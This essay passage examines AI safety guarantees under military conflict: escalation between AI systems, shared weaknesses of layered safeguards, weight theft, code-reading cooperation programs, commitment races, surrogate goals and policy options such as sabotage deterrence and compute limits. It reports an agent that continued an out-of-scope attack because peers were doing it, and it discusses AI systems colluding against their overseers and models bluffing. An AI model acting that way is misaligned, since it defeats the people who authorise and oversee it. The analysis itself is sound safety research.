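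A wartime specification would need exact definitions of an attack, a civilian and a surrender. The laws of war also require commanders to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and nobody has a formula for that. Narrower specifications, such as never firing outside a marked area, are more realistic. They make people who live outside the area safer, although enemy soldiers who discover the boundary can stand just beyond it.

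The verifier would need time. Großmann cites proofs that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network can be extremely slow in the worst case, and that no method can check every program. These results don't rule out proofs for systems designed to be easy to check. But nobody can yet prove that a leading language model will behave safely in every situation it might meet, and each wartime update would need a new proof. A more practical design might let an AI without such a proof propose actions while a small, proven component blocks any that fall outside the marked area.

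### Two safe systems can make an unsafe pair

In the earlier border example, two systems built never to attack first still ended up fighting after a false alarm. How far such a conflict escalates depends on how each side responds. Suppose attacks are ranked from level 1, which might be jamming a radar, to level 10, which might be destroying a city. Both systems answer any attack one level higher, and System A's sensors wrongly report a level 3 attack. The table shows what happens next, and what would happen if both systems answered one level lower instead.

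| Event | Answer one level higher | Answer one level lower |
|---|---|---|
| A's false alarm | 3 | 3 |
| A's reply | 4 | 2 |
| B's reply | 5 | 1 |
| A's next reply | 6 | 0 (no attack) |
| B's next reply | 7 | None needed |

Under the first rule, the fighting escalates until one side runs out of weapons or is destroyed, even though both systems obey their rules throughout. Under the second rule, the same false alarm leads to two real attacks, at levels 2 and 1, and then the fighting stops.

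In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false. A rule to respond automatically to every reported attack would have left no room for his judgement.

The fighting can die out even if the two sides follow different rules. If A answers each attack with *a* times the force and B answers with *b* times, each full exchange multiplies the force by *ab*, so the fighting shrinks whenever *ab* is less than 1. If A answers with half the force and B with one and a half times, the product is 0.75, and after ten exchanges the force is down to about 6% of its starting level. If B answers with three times the force, the product is 1.5 and the fighting grows despite A's restraint. A friendly AI can therefore end some of these conflicts by itself, but not if its opponent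 is aggressive enough.

The lower-reply rule also requires each side to judge correctly how hard the other has hit it. If both systems overestimate every attack by one level, a reply meant to be one level lower will match the attack, and the exchange will never end. People made this kind of mistake in a 2003 experiment at University College London, where pairs of volunteers took turns pressing on each other's fingers and were told to match the force they had just felt. The force rose quickly because people underestimate the force they apply themselves.

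An enemy can also exploit restraint. If it knows that every attack will bring a weaker reply, it can attack and gain more than it loses. A system could limit its reply only while an attack is unconfirmed, and keep the option of a full reply once humans have checked. This protects against false alarms and still deters open attacks, though it gives the enemy a reason to keep its attacks ambiguous.

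Großmann argues more generally that well-aligned systems can form a harmful group. He quotes an agent from the Hugging Face break-in that recognised the attack was outside the intended scope of its task but continued anyway, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent is a poor example of a safe system, but its reasoning suggests that it might have stopped if it had been working alone.

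A useful guarantee would therefore have to cover A and B together, which is difficult because A's engineers don't control B. They could include every reply B might make in E, or learn B's rule in advance. Programs that can read each other's code can sometimes prove that they will cooperate, but armies rarely share their code with each other.

### Why several safeguards may fail together

Developers often use several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, an approach engineers call defence in depth. A common picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes in all the slices line up.

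Combining safeguards can greatly reduce the chance of total failure if they fail independently, meaning that one failing doesn't make another more likely to fail. Five independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together only once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵ = 0.00001). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten such safeguards, which would all fail together once in 10 billion cases. It also describes the opposite extreme, in which all the safeguards fail in exactly the same cases and the chance of total failure stays at 10%, however many there are.

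Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of using several safeguards. If failures of the five safeguards are independent in 99% of cases but all five fail in the other 1%, the chance of total failure is just over 1%, about 1,000 times the figure for fully independent safeguards. That is the risk from accidents, whereas an opponent who finds the shared weakness will use it every time.

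Dung and Mai checked seven AI alignment methods against seven conditions in which they might fail. They tentatively concluded that many of the methods share weaknesses, though some differ considerably. Adding a different kind of safeguard can therefore help more than adding a more reliable one of the same kind. If a filter fails 10% of the time, a second filter that misses exactly the same cases adds nothing, while an independent human check that fails 30% of the time lowers the combined failure rate to 3%.

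One shared condition on their list is that people aren't willing to make the sacrifices that safety requires. War makes this more likely. A commander who thinks the safeguards are too slow may order his staff to switch off the filters, skip human approval and load a less restricted model on the same afternoon. The safeguards might be technically independent, but one person's decision could remove them all.

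Opponents can also learn from partial success. A lock with five wheels of ten digits has 100,000 combinations, but if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 50 tries. Similarly, a system that reveals which safeguard blocked an attack may let an attacker get past the safeguards one at a time. Developers can reduce this risk by making the system respond the same way whichever safeguard blocked the attack, and by cutting off anyone who keeps trying.

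### What happens when someone steals or retrains the weights

Tests on one set of weights are evidence only about those weights. If someone retrains the model, the result is a new system, and the old guarantee no longer applies. The 10,000 border incidents that the original model handled without a failure would have to be run again, because even a small amount of narrow training can have broad effects, as the emergent misalignment experiments showed.

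A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its filters, terms of use or human approval. Only the safeguards in the weights remain, and the thief can weaken those too, as EdgeRunner AI did legitimately with its own military model.

Some protection can survive retraining. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's pre-training data. The model then resisted attempts to teach it that knowledge more than ten times as well as models protected only by later safety training. Because this method works by keeping knowledge out of the model, it is better suited to a civilian model, which never needs to know about biological weapons, than to a military model whose buyer wants it to know about war.

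Stealing a system's weights also endangers the copy that the developer still controls, because the enemy can search the stolen copy for failures. The Go adversaries didn't need the weights, only a copy to play against. Practising against a similar system may be enough. Wang and colleagues report that the ring adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another strong program. Human players have used the same idea against several other programs.

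Armies should expect to lose some copies of their AI models to enemies. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 and later displayed what it said was a working copy. Armies can keep their most capable models off equipment that might be captured, but a drone that relies on a distant server will stop working properly if the enemy jams its connection. They can also check a digital fingerprint of a model's weights before each use to confirm that it is the version they tested. This protects against tampering with their own systems, but it can't stop an enemy from running a modified copy.

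The guarantees discussed here depend on different assumptions, and conflict threatens some of those assumptions more than others.

| Guarantee | What it assumes | Does conflict break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low failure rate in tests | Real cases resemble the test cases | Yes, if an opponent can search for failures and cause them |
| Resistance to a known attack | The opponent won't find a new one | Usually, judging by Go |
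| Resistance up to a stated cost | The opponent can't or won't spend more | Only if the opponent has enough time and computing power |
| Proof based on a world model | The model covers everything the enemy can do | Not inside the model, but an unforeseen invention can |
| Never striking first | Sensors can tell real attacks from false ones | The system may keep the rule and still start a war by mistake |
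| Answering one level lower | Both sides follow the rule and judge attacks accurately | Yes, if deception inflates the replies or a rival exploits the restraint |
| Several safeguards | They don't share a weakness | Yes, if an opponent finds a shared weakness or one order removes them all |
| Tests of particular weights | The weights in use are the ones tested | Yes for a retrained copy, and theft helps the enemy attack the original |

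## Could AI systems on opposing sides reach agreements and keep them?

AI systems could in principle keep agreements that human enemies can't, because one program can read another's code before agreeing to cooperate. The proofs of this apply only to short programs that are sure to run the code they show, and nobody can yet read a large language model that way. Enemies could also put pressure on an AI that cares about people by threatening to harm them, and the ability to make firm commitments can lead to disasters as well as agreements.

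### Why do rational enemies fight?

War destroys things that both sides want, so rational enemies should prefer a settlement to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them from reaching one. In his model, sides A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything, but A loses c_A and B loses c_B from the fighting whoever wins. War is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. As long as neither side likes gambling, both prefer any split that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B to war.

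Suppose two sides, A and B, are in dispute over something worth 1 to each. If A has a 60% chance of winning a war and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. The losses from fighting make any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 better for both sides than war.

Disagreement about who would win can eliminate the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. If A believes its own chance is 80%, it demands at least 0.7. If B believes A's chance is only 40%, it offers at most 0.5, so no deal is possible. The same is true whenever A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's by more than the combined costs of war, here 0.2. Lower costs therefore make war harder to avoid. If machines did most of the fighting and each side's cost fell to 0.02, a gap of just over 4 percentage points would be enough to rule out a deal.

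Two fully rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, as Yudkowsky's two copies of one AI did when they pooled their evidence. But each side knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't, and can get better terms by appearing stronger than it is. Secrecy can also help it win if war comes. Fearon gives the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5 as one example. Many Russians looked down on Japan's army before the war, perhaps because the army had concealed its abilities. Language models bluff too, and in Payne's simulated nuclear crises, Claude often went further than it had announced.

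Some disputes seem impossible to divide, such as which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. Fearon found this a less convincing explanation for war, because the sides can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem, because a lottery works only if something makes the loser accept the result. In the example above, a lottery that gives A a 60% chance of the whole prize is worth 0.6 to it, compared with 0.5 for war. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing, and war is still worth 0.5, so it fights.

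*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis became a war is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

### When one side is growing stronger

Even if both sides agree on who would win today, a deal can fail because the balance of power is about to change. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1 this year and 1 next year. If they went to war today, A would have an 80% chance of winning, the winner would keep everything in both years, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War today is therefore worth 1.5 to A (80% of 2, minus 0.1).

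If A waits, B's new AI systems will cut A's chance of winning to 20%, and B will then concede at most 0.3. Even if B gives up everything this year, peace is worth at most 1.3 to A, less than the 1.5 A expects from attacking, so A attacks. B would promise a larger share next year, but A knows that B will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong. If A's chance would fall only to 70%, A could count on at least 0.6 next year and would accept any share above 0.9 now.

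The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that such shifts in power would make peace unusually hard between humans and AI systems that have comparable power and conflicting goals. AI systems improve steadily with more data and computing power, gain some abilities suddenly, and may speed up their own development. Some possible bargains would also shift power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and one that humans allowed to improve itself a little would be stronger.

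Goldstein also expects such a war to be hard to limit. Human enemies often hold back without any formal agreement, by stopping at lines that both recognise, such as a coastline or the use of poison gas. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious meeting points focal points. Goldstein illustrates the choice with these payoffs:

| | B fights a limited war | B fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
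| A fights a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| A fights a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Each side does better by holding back only if it is more than 50% sure the other will too. Focal points provide that confidence, but they usually need some symmetry. An army that spares enemy cities expects the enemy to spare its own, but an AI may have no cities or civilians to protect. Its data centres may also stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating symmetry artificially, for example by publishing a list that matches each human city to a cluster of the AI's computers.

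His argument applies only partly to AI systems that serve rival states. Both states have cities, civilians and data centres, so most of the old focal points remain, and two similar AI systems may interpret evidence in similar ways. But fast-changing power is just as much of a problem between them, and so is measuring it, because a score on an AI test doesn't show how likely a state is to win a war.

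### Programs that read each other's code

Programs might be able to inspect each other's intentions, which human leaders can't do. The earlier game between two developers applies here too, with "cooperate" replacing "keep the safeguard" and "defect" replacing "drop it". Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Played once, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and selfish players will both defect.

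In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it moves. This one is enough for cooperation:

```
if other_program == this_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit a program that cooperates only when the other program's text matches its own, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, a stable outcome among programs that can read one another's code. It doesn't require repeated play or a court to enforce it. However, two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so the players still have to settle on the better one.

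Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. A single extra space in one copy would stop the two from cooperating, and rival armies would almost never write identical programs. The paper also studies a more tolerant program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it.

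It isn't obvious that two FairBots would ever cooperate, since each is waiting for proof about the other. If each simply ran the other's code to find out, neither would finish. The solution is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The argument has four steps:

1. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
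2. If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will find proof that the other cooperates, and will cooperate itself. P will then be true.
3. The formal system can establish step 2 from the two programs' code, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove P. The proof that each FairBot is looking for therefore exists, and both cooperate.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that the axioms prove only true statements. It also cooperates with a FairBot written in another programming language. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could have got 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get that higher payoff. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also looks for a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

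| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of itself | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| FairBot in another language | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Program that always cooperates | Exploits it | Both cooperate | Exploits it |
| Program that always defects | Both defect | Both defect | Both defect |

The original FairBot may search for a proof forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies versions that search only proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies of such a version cooperate if the limit is high enough, but *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit limit for a specific system as an open problem. Other researchers have since used computers to check proofs of this kind of cooperation.

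Levine also describes programs that simulate their opponent instead of proving anything about it. They sometimes act without simulating, to avoid an endless loop. Two programs that each cooperate outright 5% of the time, and otherwise copy what their simulated opponent does, always cooperate with each other, after about 20 levels of simulation on average. But a program that always defects can exploit them 5% of the time.

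### Why reading the code may not be enough

A rival can display one program and run another. With the payoffs above, suppose A's code is genuine and a genuine opponent will cooperate only if A does. Cooperating is worth 3 to A if the opponent's code is genuine and 0 if it is fake, while defecting is worth 1 either way, so A should cooperate if the chance of a fake is below two thirds. In war, betrayal may mean destruction, and if A values that outcome at −20 instead of 0, it should cooperate only if the chance of a fake is below about 9%. Even genuine code doesn't fully guarantee cooperation, because a general may be able to override the program or replace it the next day.

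Trained neural networks pose a harder problem than fake code. FairBot's rule is visible in a few lines of code, but Levine points out that even the engineers who design modern AI systems can often understand how those systems reason only by reading the text they produce while working. An enemy's model might write misleading text, and newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down.

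CliqueBot's method doesn't require anyone to understand the network, since two sides could compare digital fingerprints of their models' weights. But models with identical weights can act differently. Payne's two copies of Claude had different orders and fought a simulated nuclear war. The comparison would also have to cover the instructions, connected tools and anything else that affects what the model does, and rival armies won't give their models the same orders.

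Openness also helps attackers. PrudentBot exploits any program whose code shows that it will cooperate unconditionally, so a trusting AI that publishes its code may invite betrayal. The Go experiments showed that an attacker can learn a lot by practising against a fixed copy of its target. Revealing a military AI's code could show its peaceful intentions, but also where its sensors fail. Each side might compromise by showing only a small, simple component that can stop its AI from attacking. The rest of the code could stay secret, although the other side would still need to know that nothing could bypass that component.

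Levine warns that AI systems able to read one another could collude against the people they serve. Humans might not be able to detect such a deal. Two opposing military AIs could agree to stop fighting, which might be welcome, or agree to ignore both governments.

Fear of punishment might also hold a deal together, without anyone having to read the AIs' code. The online essay *Defect or Cooperate* imagines ten equally powerful AIs with incompatible goals, each holding a tenth of the resources. An AI that tries to seize everything gets it all if it succeeds and nothing if the other nine stop it. Suppose an AI that cooperates is as likely to keep its tenth as the others are to stop a cheat. Cooperating is then the better choice once that likelihood reaches about 91%. At 90% it is slightly better to cheat, and at 50% every AI would try. The deal also depends on the AIs staying roughly equal,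 so the fast growth that worries Goldstein could undermine it too.

### Threats against an AI that cares about people

As Christiano points out, an aligned AI has more to lose from threats against people, so a threat can be less believable and still work on it. Suppose an extortioner demands something worth 10 to both sides and threatens harm that the AI values at −50. An AI that minimises its expected loss will give in if it thinks the threat has more than a 20% chance of being real. If it cared twice as much about the victims, it would give in at anything above 10%.

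If the extortioner gains 10 when the AI gives in and loses 5 by carrying out the threat when the AI refuses, it benefits on average only if the AI gives in more than a third of the time. An AI known to refuse almost always would therefore attract few threats from rational enemies, and could protect people that way without caring about them any less.

But people suffer when an AI refuses an extortioner that is irrational, doubts the AI's resolve or has already bound itself to act. Giving in to prevent this may encourage further threats. Readable code doesn't clearly favour either side, because the AI could prove that it will refuse and the extortioner could prove that it will carry out the threat regardless.

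### When commitments collide

The game of Chicken, named after drivers who head straight at each other, shows what happens when both sides make such commitments. These are the payoffs that Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use for the basic game:

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

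If A visibly commits to daring, B's best reply is to swerve and get 1 instead of −9. The same holds for A if B commits, so each side wants to commit first. If both commit before learning that the other has, they crash.

If a side without a commitment swerves, committing is the better choice when the chance that the other side has secretly committed is below one sixth. In one equilibrium, each side refuses to swerve one sixth of the time, and they crash in 1 game out of 36. That risk might be tolerable for two companies in a price dispute, but not for two nuclear powers.

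Researchers call the competition to commit first a commitment race. AI could make it worse, because software can commit itself within moments of starting, before it has learned anything about its opponent. If others can read its code, they are also more likely to believe its commitments, which makes committing more tempting. A friendly AI might adopt a rule of ignoring all commitments designed to exploit it, but that rule is itself an early commitment and can conflict with those made by others.

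One response is to put a rescue clause into the programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that first work out what their default instructions would do. If the result would be wasteful, and both programs contain suitable clauses, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. But rescue clauses can change how people play. If two drivers know that a device will always swerve both cars at the last moment, each has more reason to keep driving straight. A driver who expected a payoff of 5 may also refuse a device that would leave them with 3.

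### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal changes what an enemy threatens. The developer makes the AI care about preventing something harmless as much as it cares about protecting the real victims. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his AI agent leaves a market. Bob makes the agent care just as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses to leave the market and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

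In the earlier extortion case, suppose the AI gives in to 60% of threats. It loses 10 when it gives in and 50 when it doesn't, so it loses 26 per threat on average. If the extortioner switches to a harmless surrogate threat, and would lose just as much by carrying it out, the AI's average loss falls to 6. The extortioner still gains 4 on average, so it has no reason to object. The developer also doesn't need to work out how strong the extortioner's position is, as it would if it offered a payment to be left alone.

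For this to work, the AI must respond to the surrogate threat exactly as it would to the real one, and the extortioner must believe that it will. But if both threats work equally well, the extortioner might still choose the real one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the AI slightly less willing to give in to real threats. Using a surrogate works only against an enemy who threatens harm to gain leverage. An army that wants to destroy a bridge for military reasons won't accept a substitute.

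The researchers tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a real threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or face damaging rumours. The models could only give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled each response 20 times.

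They compared four methods. The first explained the surrogate goal in the prompt. The second fine-tuned the model to treat surrogate and real threats alike. The third used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding real one and respond to the translation. The fourth added fine-tuning to the translation step. The second method and a version of the three-step method worked about equally well, and both matched the model's usual response to real threats far better than the first did.

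The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers worried that a model might start protecting money from fire when nobody was making a threat, for instance by campaigning against an artwork that involved burning banknotes, so they tested for this with 1,216 further scenarios. Fine-tuning and the simple prompt caused strong unwanted effects in some tests and models. The three-step method mostly avoids these effects because it doesn't change requests that aren't surrogate threats. Its separate steps might also be easier for an opponent to inspect than a change spread through a model's weights.

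Preliminary tests also showed that models handle threats badly. Some never gave in, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions against this before running their other tests. An AI that gives in to pointless threats is a poor negotiator, though the models tested were old, and the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5 in April 2024. The experiments also tested only the target of the threats, so they don't show whether a hostile AI would believe the target's surrogate goal was real and switch to threatening it.

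### Changing the game without deciding who would win

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called safe Pareto improvements in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if that is true no matter how the parties would have played the original game, so they don't need to agree on who would have won.

That matters in Chicken. Both players might expect to dare while the other swerves, and so expect 5 each. A coin toss to decide who swerves is worth only 3 on average, and both would reject it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is to replace the game with one that has the same strategic structure and better results:

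| What the players choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The improvement comes from an extra option in this version of Chicken. B can concede completely, which gives A 8 and B 0. B would never do this in the original game, because swerving always gives it more. But the two players' payoffs total 8 when B concedes, compared with 6 when one or both swerve.

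The players first bind themselves to the new rules, then secretly write "dare" or "swerve" on paper. If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B concedes and A transfers 3 to B, leaving A with 5 and B with 3. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, so each gets −2 on average.

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player's best choice stays the same. In the equilibrium where each player dares one sixth of the time, the average payoff rises from about 2.7 to 3.8, and the chance of a real crash falls from 2.8% to 1.2%. A player who was sure of winning 5 still expects 5, so has no reason to refuse.

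This assumes that the players treat two games with the same structure in the same way, as does *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). People don't always do so, and Payne's models changed their behaviour a great deal between scenarios. Someone other than the players can also use the method. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), a person who has to pick which of two games others will play can sometimes tell which is better without predicting how they will play either.

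Players may also have several safe improvements to choose from, and they can disagree about which to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested different kinds of safe improvement on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size, from three moves per player to nine. Allowing payments between the players made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. Payments also tended to make the choice among them harder, because the players could then argue over how to share the gains.

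The deal also needs enforcement. Once B has conceded, A holds 8 and owes B 3. If nothing forces A to hand over the 3, B should expect to end up with 0 and won't concede. Safe Pareto improvements avoid arguments about who would have won, but they don't solve Fearon's commitment problem. For that, two AI systems would need code that each could trust, or an outside power able to enforce the deal.

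## What can governments do to weaken the pressure?

Governments can try to win the race with a safe system, deter rivals from seeking dominance, agree on limits, or restrict a few of the most dangerous uses. To work well, each approach requires a government to observe different things about its rivals. By December 2026, the US and China had a spoken understanding that humans should be involved in major military decisions, but they hadn't announced any limit on AI development.

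### Winning with a safe system

Before AI companies were racing each other, the law professor John McGinnis argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that the US should support civilian research into friendly AI instead of banning or heavily regulating the technology. His main reason was that computing power brings military advantage, so countries that restrained themselves would fall behind those that didn't, and regulation would end up "empowering the worst nations on earth". He also thought that even a single country would find it very hard to stop individuals from doing the research.

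Public money, by contrast, would encourage researchers in the most technologically advanced country to work on friendly designs. If they succeeded, their AI might help prevent less friendly ones from emerging and warn governments early about the dangers of other new technologies. McGinnis also thought the fear of uncontrollable machines was overblown, because an AI needn't share human malevolence. Emergent misalignment weakens this argument, as it weakened Yudkowsky's similar one.

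The US government now makes a similar argument for staying ahead. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American AI companies had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

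McGinnis wanted the government to fund friendly AI, but this policy mostly protects the lead. The administration has left much of the safety work to the companies. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). An auditor may catch a careless company, but a voluntary accord gives the government no legal power to stop that company.

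To use a lead safely, a government has to know roughly how far ahead it is. If it overestimates its rival, it will rush unnecessarily. It must also be able to tell whether its own system is safe.

The main objection is that measures to protect a lead can make the rival more hostile. In the 2013 race model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by its enmity. If chip restrictions raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise enmity on both sides from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. The leader may also prefer to use its advantage to go faster, as Hegseth's January memo to the US defence department suggests.

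Supporters can reply that without a lead, nobody has any room to be careful. That is partly right, but the lead has to be large. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the US is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In the 2013 model, a leader takes the most risk when its rival is that close.

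A comfortable lead would reduce the pressure on developers to drop safeguards, and it would keep a careful system from losing out to a reckless one. But it wouldn't protect the system from an opponent who attacks its safeguards, and it could tempt a rival that is falling behind to attack early.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states stop one another from seeking AI dominance. If one state makes an aggressive bid for it, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if those fail, bomb the data centre. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

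Rivals have a reason to sabotage a state's AI project whether or not the state can control the AI. If it loses control, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it might gain a weapon that leaves its rivals unable to defend themselves, such as a way to find all their nuclear submarines. A state that expects sabotage has much less reason to attempt the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation among the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the situation stable, they propose that states announce in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of those data centres to avoid dangerous guesses.

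Deterrence by sabotage requires much better detection than nuclear deterrence does, because sabotage is a much milder punishment. Suppose a state gains 10 from a successful secret bid and loses 2, in damaged equipment and time, from a sabotaged one. The bid is worthwhile unless rivals detect and stop it more than 83% of the time. If the punishment were nuclear retaliation and the state lost 1,000, a 1% chance of it would be enough to deter the bid.

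It's also hard to say what should trigger sabotage. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for AI dominance may consist of many small improvements, none of which seems to justify a war. From outside, a training run for a better office assistant could look much like one for an AI that designs its own successors. If a state watches 20 harmless training runs a year and has a 5% chance of mistaking each one for a bid for dominance, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

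Attacks on AI projects also risk escalation, and the ones that deter best are often the most likely to start a war. A quiet cyberattack may pass for an ordinary software fault, in which case it delays the project without deterring anyone. A missile strike is a clear warning, but the other state may respond with missiles of its own.

The best reply is that states can sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone approves. They can only choose whether to do it with or without agreed warnings and remote data centres. This is a good reason to adopt the precautions Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't show that deterrence will hold, especially if AI progresses so fast that a state could finish its project before its rivals noticed.

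If MAIM works, it removes the largest prize in the race, and so one of the strongest reasons to neglect safety. Ordinary competition would continue, though, and Hendrycks and colleagues call AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to military strength. The strategy also relies on attacks against AI projects, and a mistaken attack could start a war even if every state's AI systems were working safely. Hendrycks and colleagues separately propose protections for model weights, which would help against theft.

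Deterrence also does little if a developer loses control of its own AI before rivals notice. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Wang wrote in a 22 November essay that it was "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. He urged AI researchers to leave the "default path".

### Agreeing on limits

States could agree to limit the largest training runs, so that no developer has to choose between being careful and keeping up. Rivals would need to check that the others were complying. They can't easily see software, but advanced AI also needs chips, buildings and electricity, which are harder to hide.

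A large run needs a site so big that a foreign government would almost certainly notice it. For example, to perform 10²⁷ calculations in 100 days, a developer would need about 290,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site draws about 400 megawatts, which is more than 300,000 American homes use on average.

Governments can't tell what the chips are doing just by seeing the site. Some checks are available now, but the most informative ones need more work.

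| Check | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where large data centres are, and roughly how big | Available now |
| Export licences and shipment records | Where sellers sent new chips | Available now, but smugglers can avoid it |
| Counting chips on site | Whether a data centre holds the declared number | Feasible now if states let inspectors in |
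| Location reports from the chips | Whether someone has moved them | Needs firmware that owners can't tamper with |
| Records of what the chips computed | Whether a training run broke the limit | Still needs research |

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do the last of these. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and check the fingerprints against the developer's account of its training runs, without copying the model. If a forbidden run had used 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This calculation applies only to chips in data centres that the inspectors know about.

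A limit on computing power also becomes less effective as methods improve. If developers learn to build the same model with a tenth of the computing power, the run above needs only 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts, and the site looks like many ordinary data centres. States would regularly have to negotiate a lower limit. A limit on training would not stop an army from using models it already has, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

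If small violations give little advantage, inspectors only need to catch the large ones, which are the easiest to see. This would work best at the frontier, where the biggest training runs still need enormous sites.

### Trading technology for restraint

A state that is behind may want something in return for accepting limits. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a bargain in which the lagging state gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The bargain is based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power, partly from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

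Paying the laggard to stop racing would be simpler than sharing technology, but it often wouldn't work. If the leader pays in one lump sum, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the laggard can no longer catch up, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree to the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the agreement.

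The size of the gap between the leader and a laggard matters. In the model, if small advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard not to compete, provided the laggard is far enough behind. If those advances are more valuable and being first matters a great deal, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. In some cases the gap must be neither too large nor too small.

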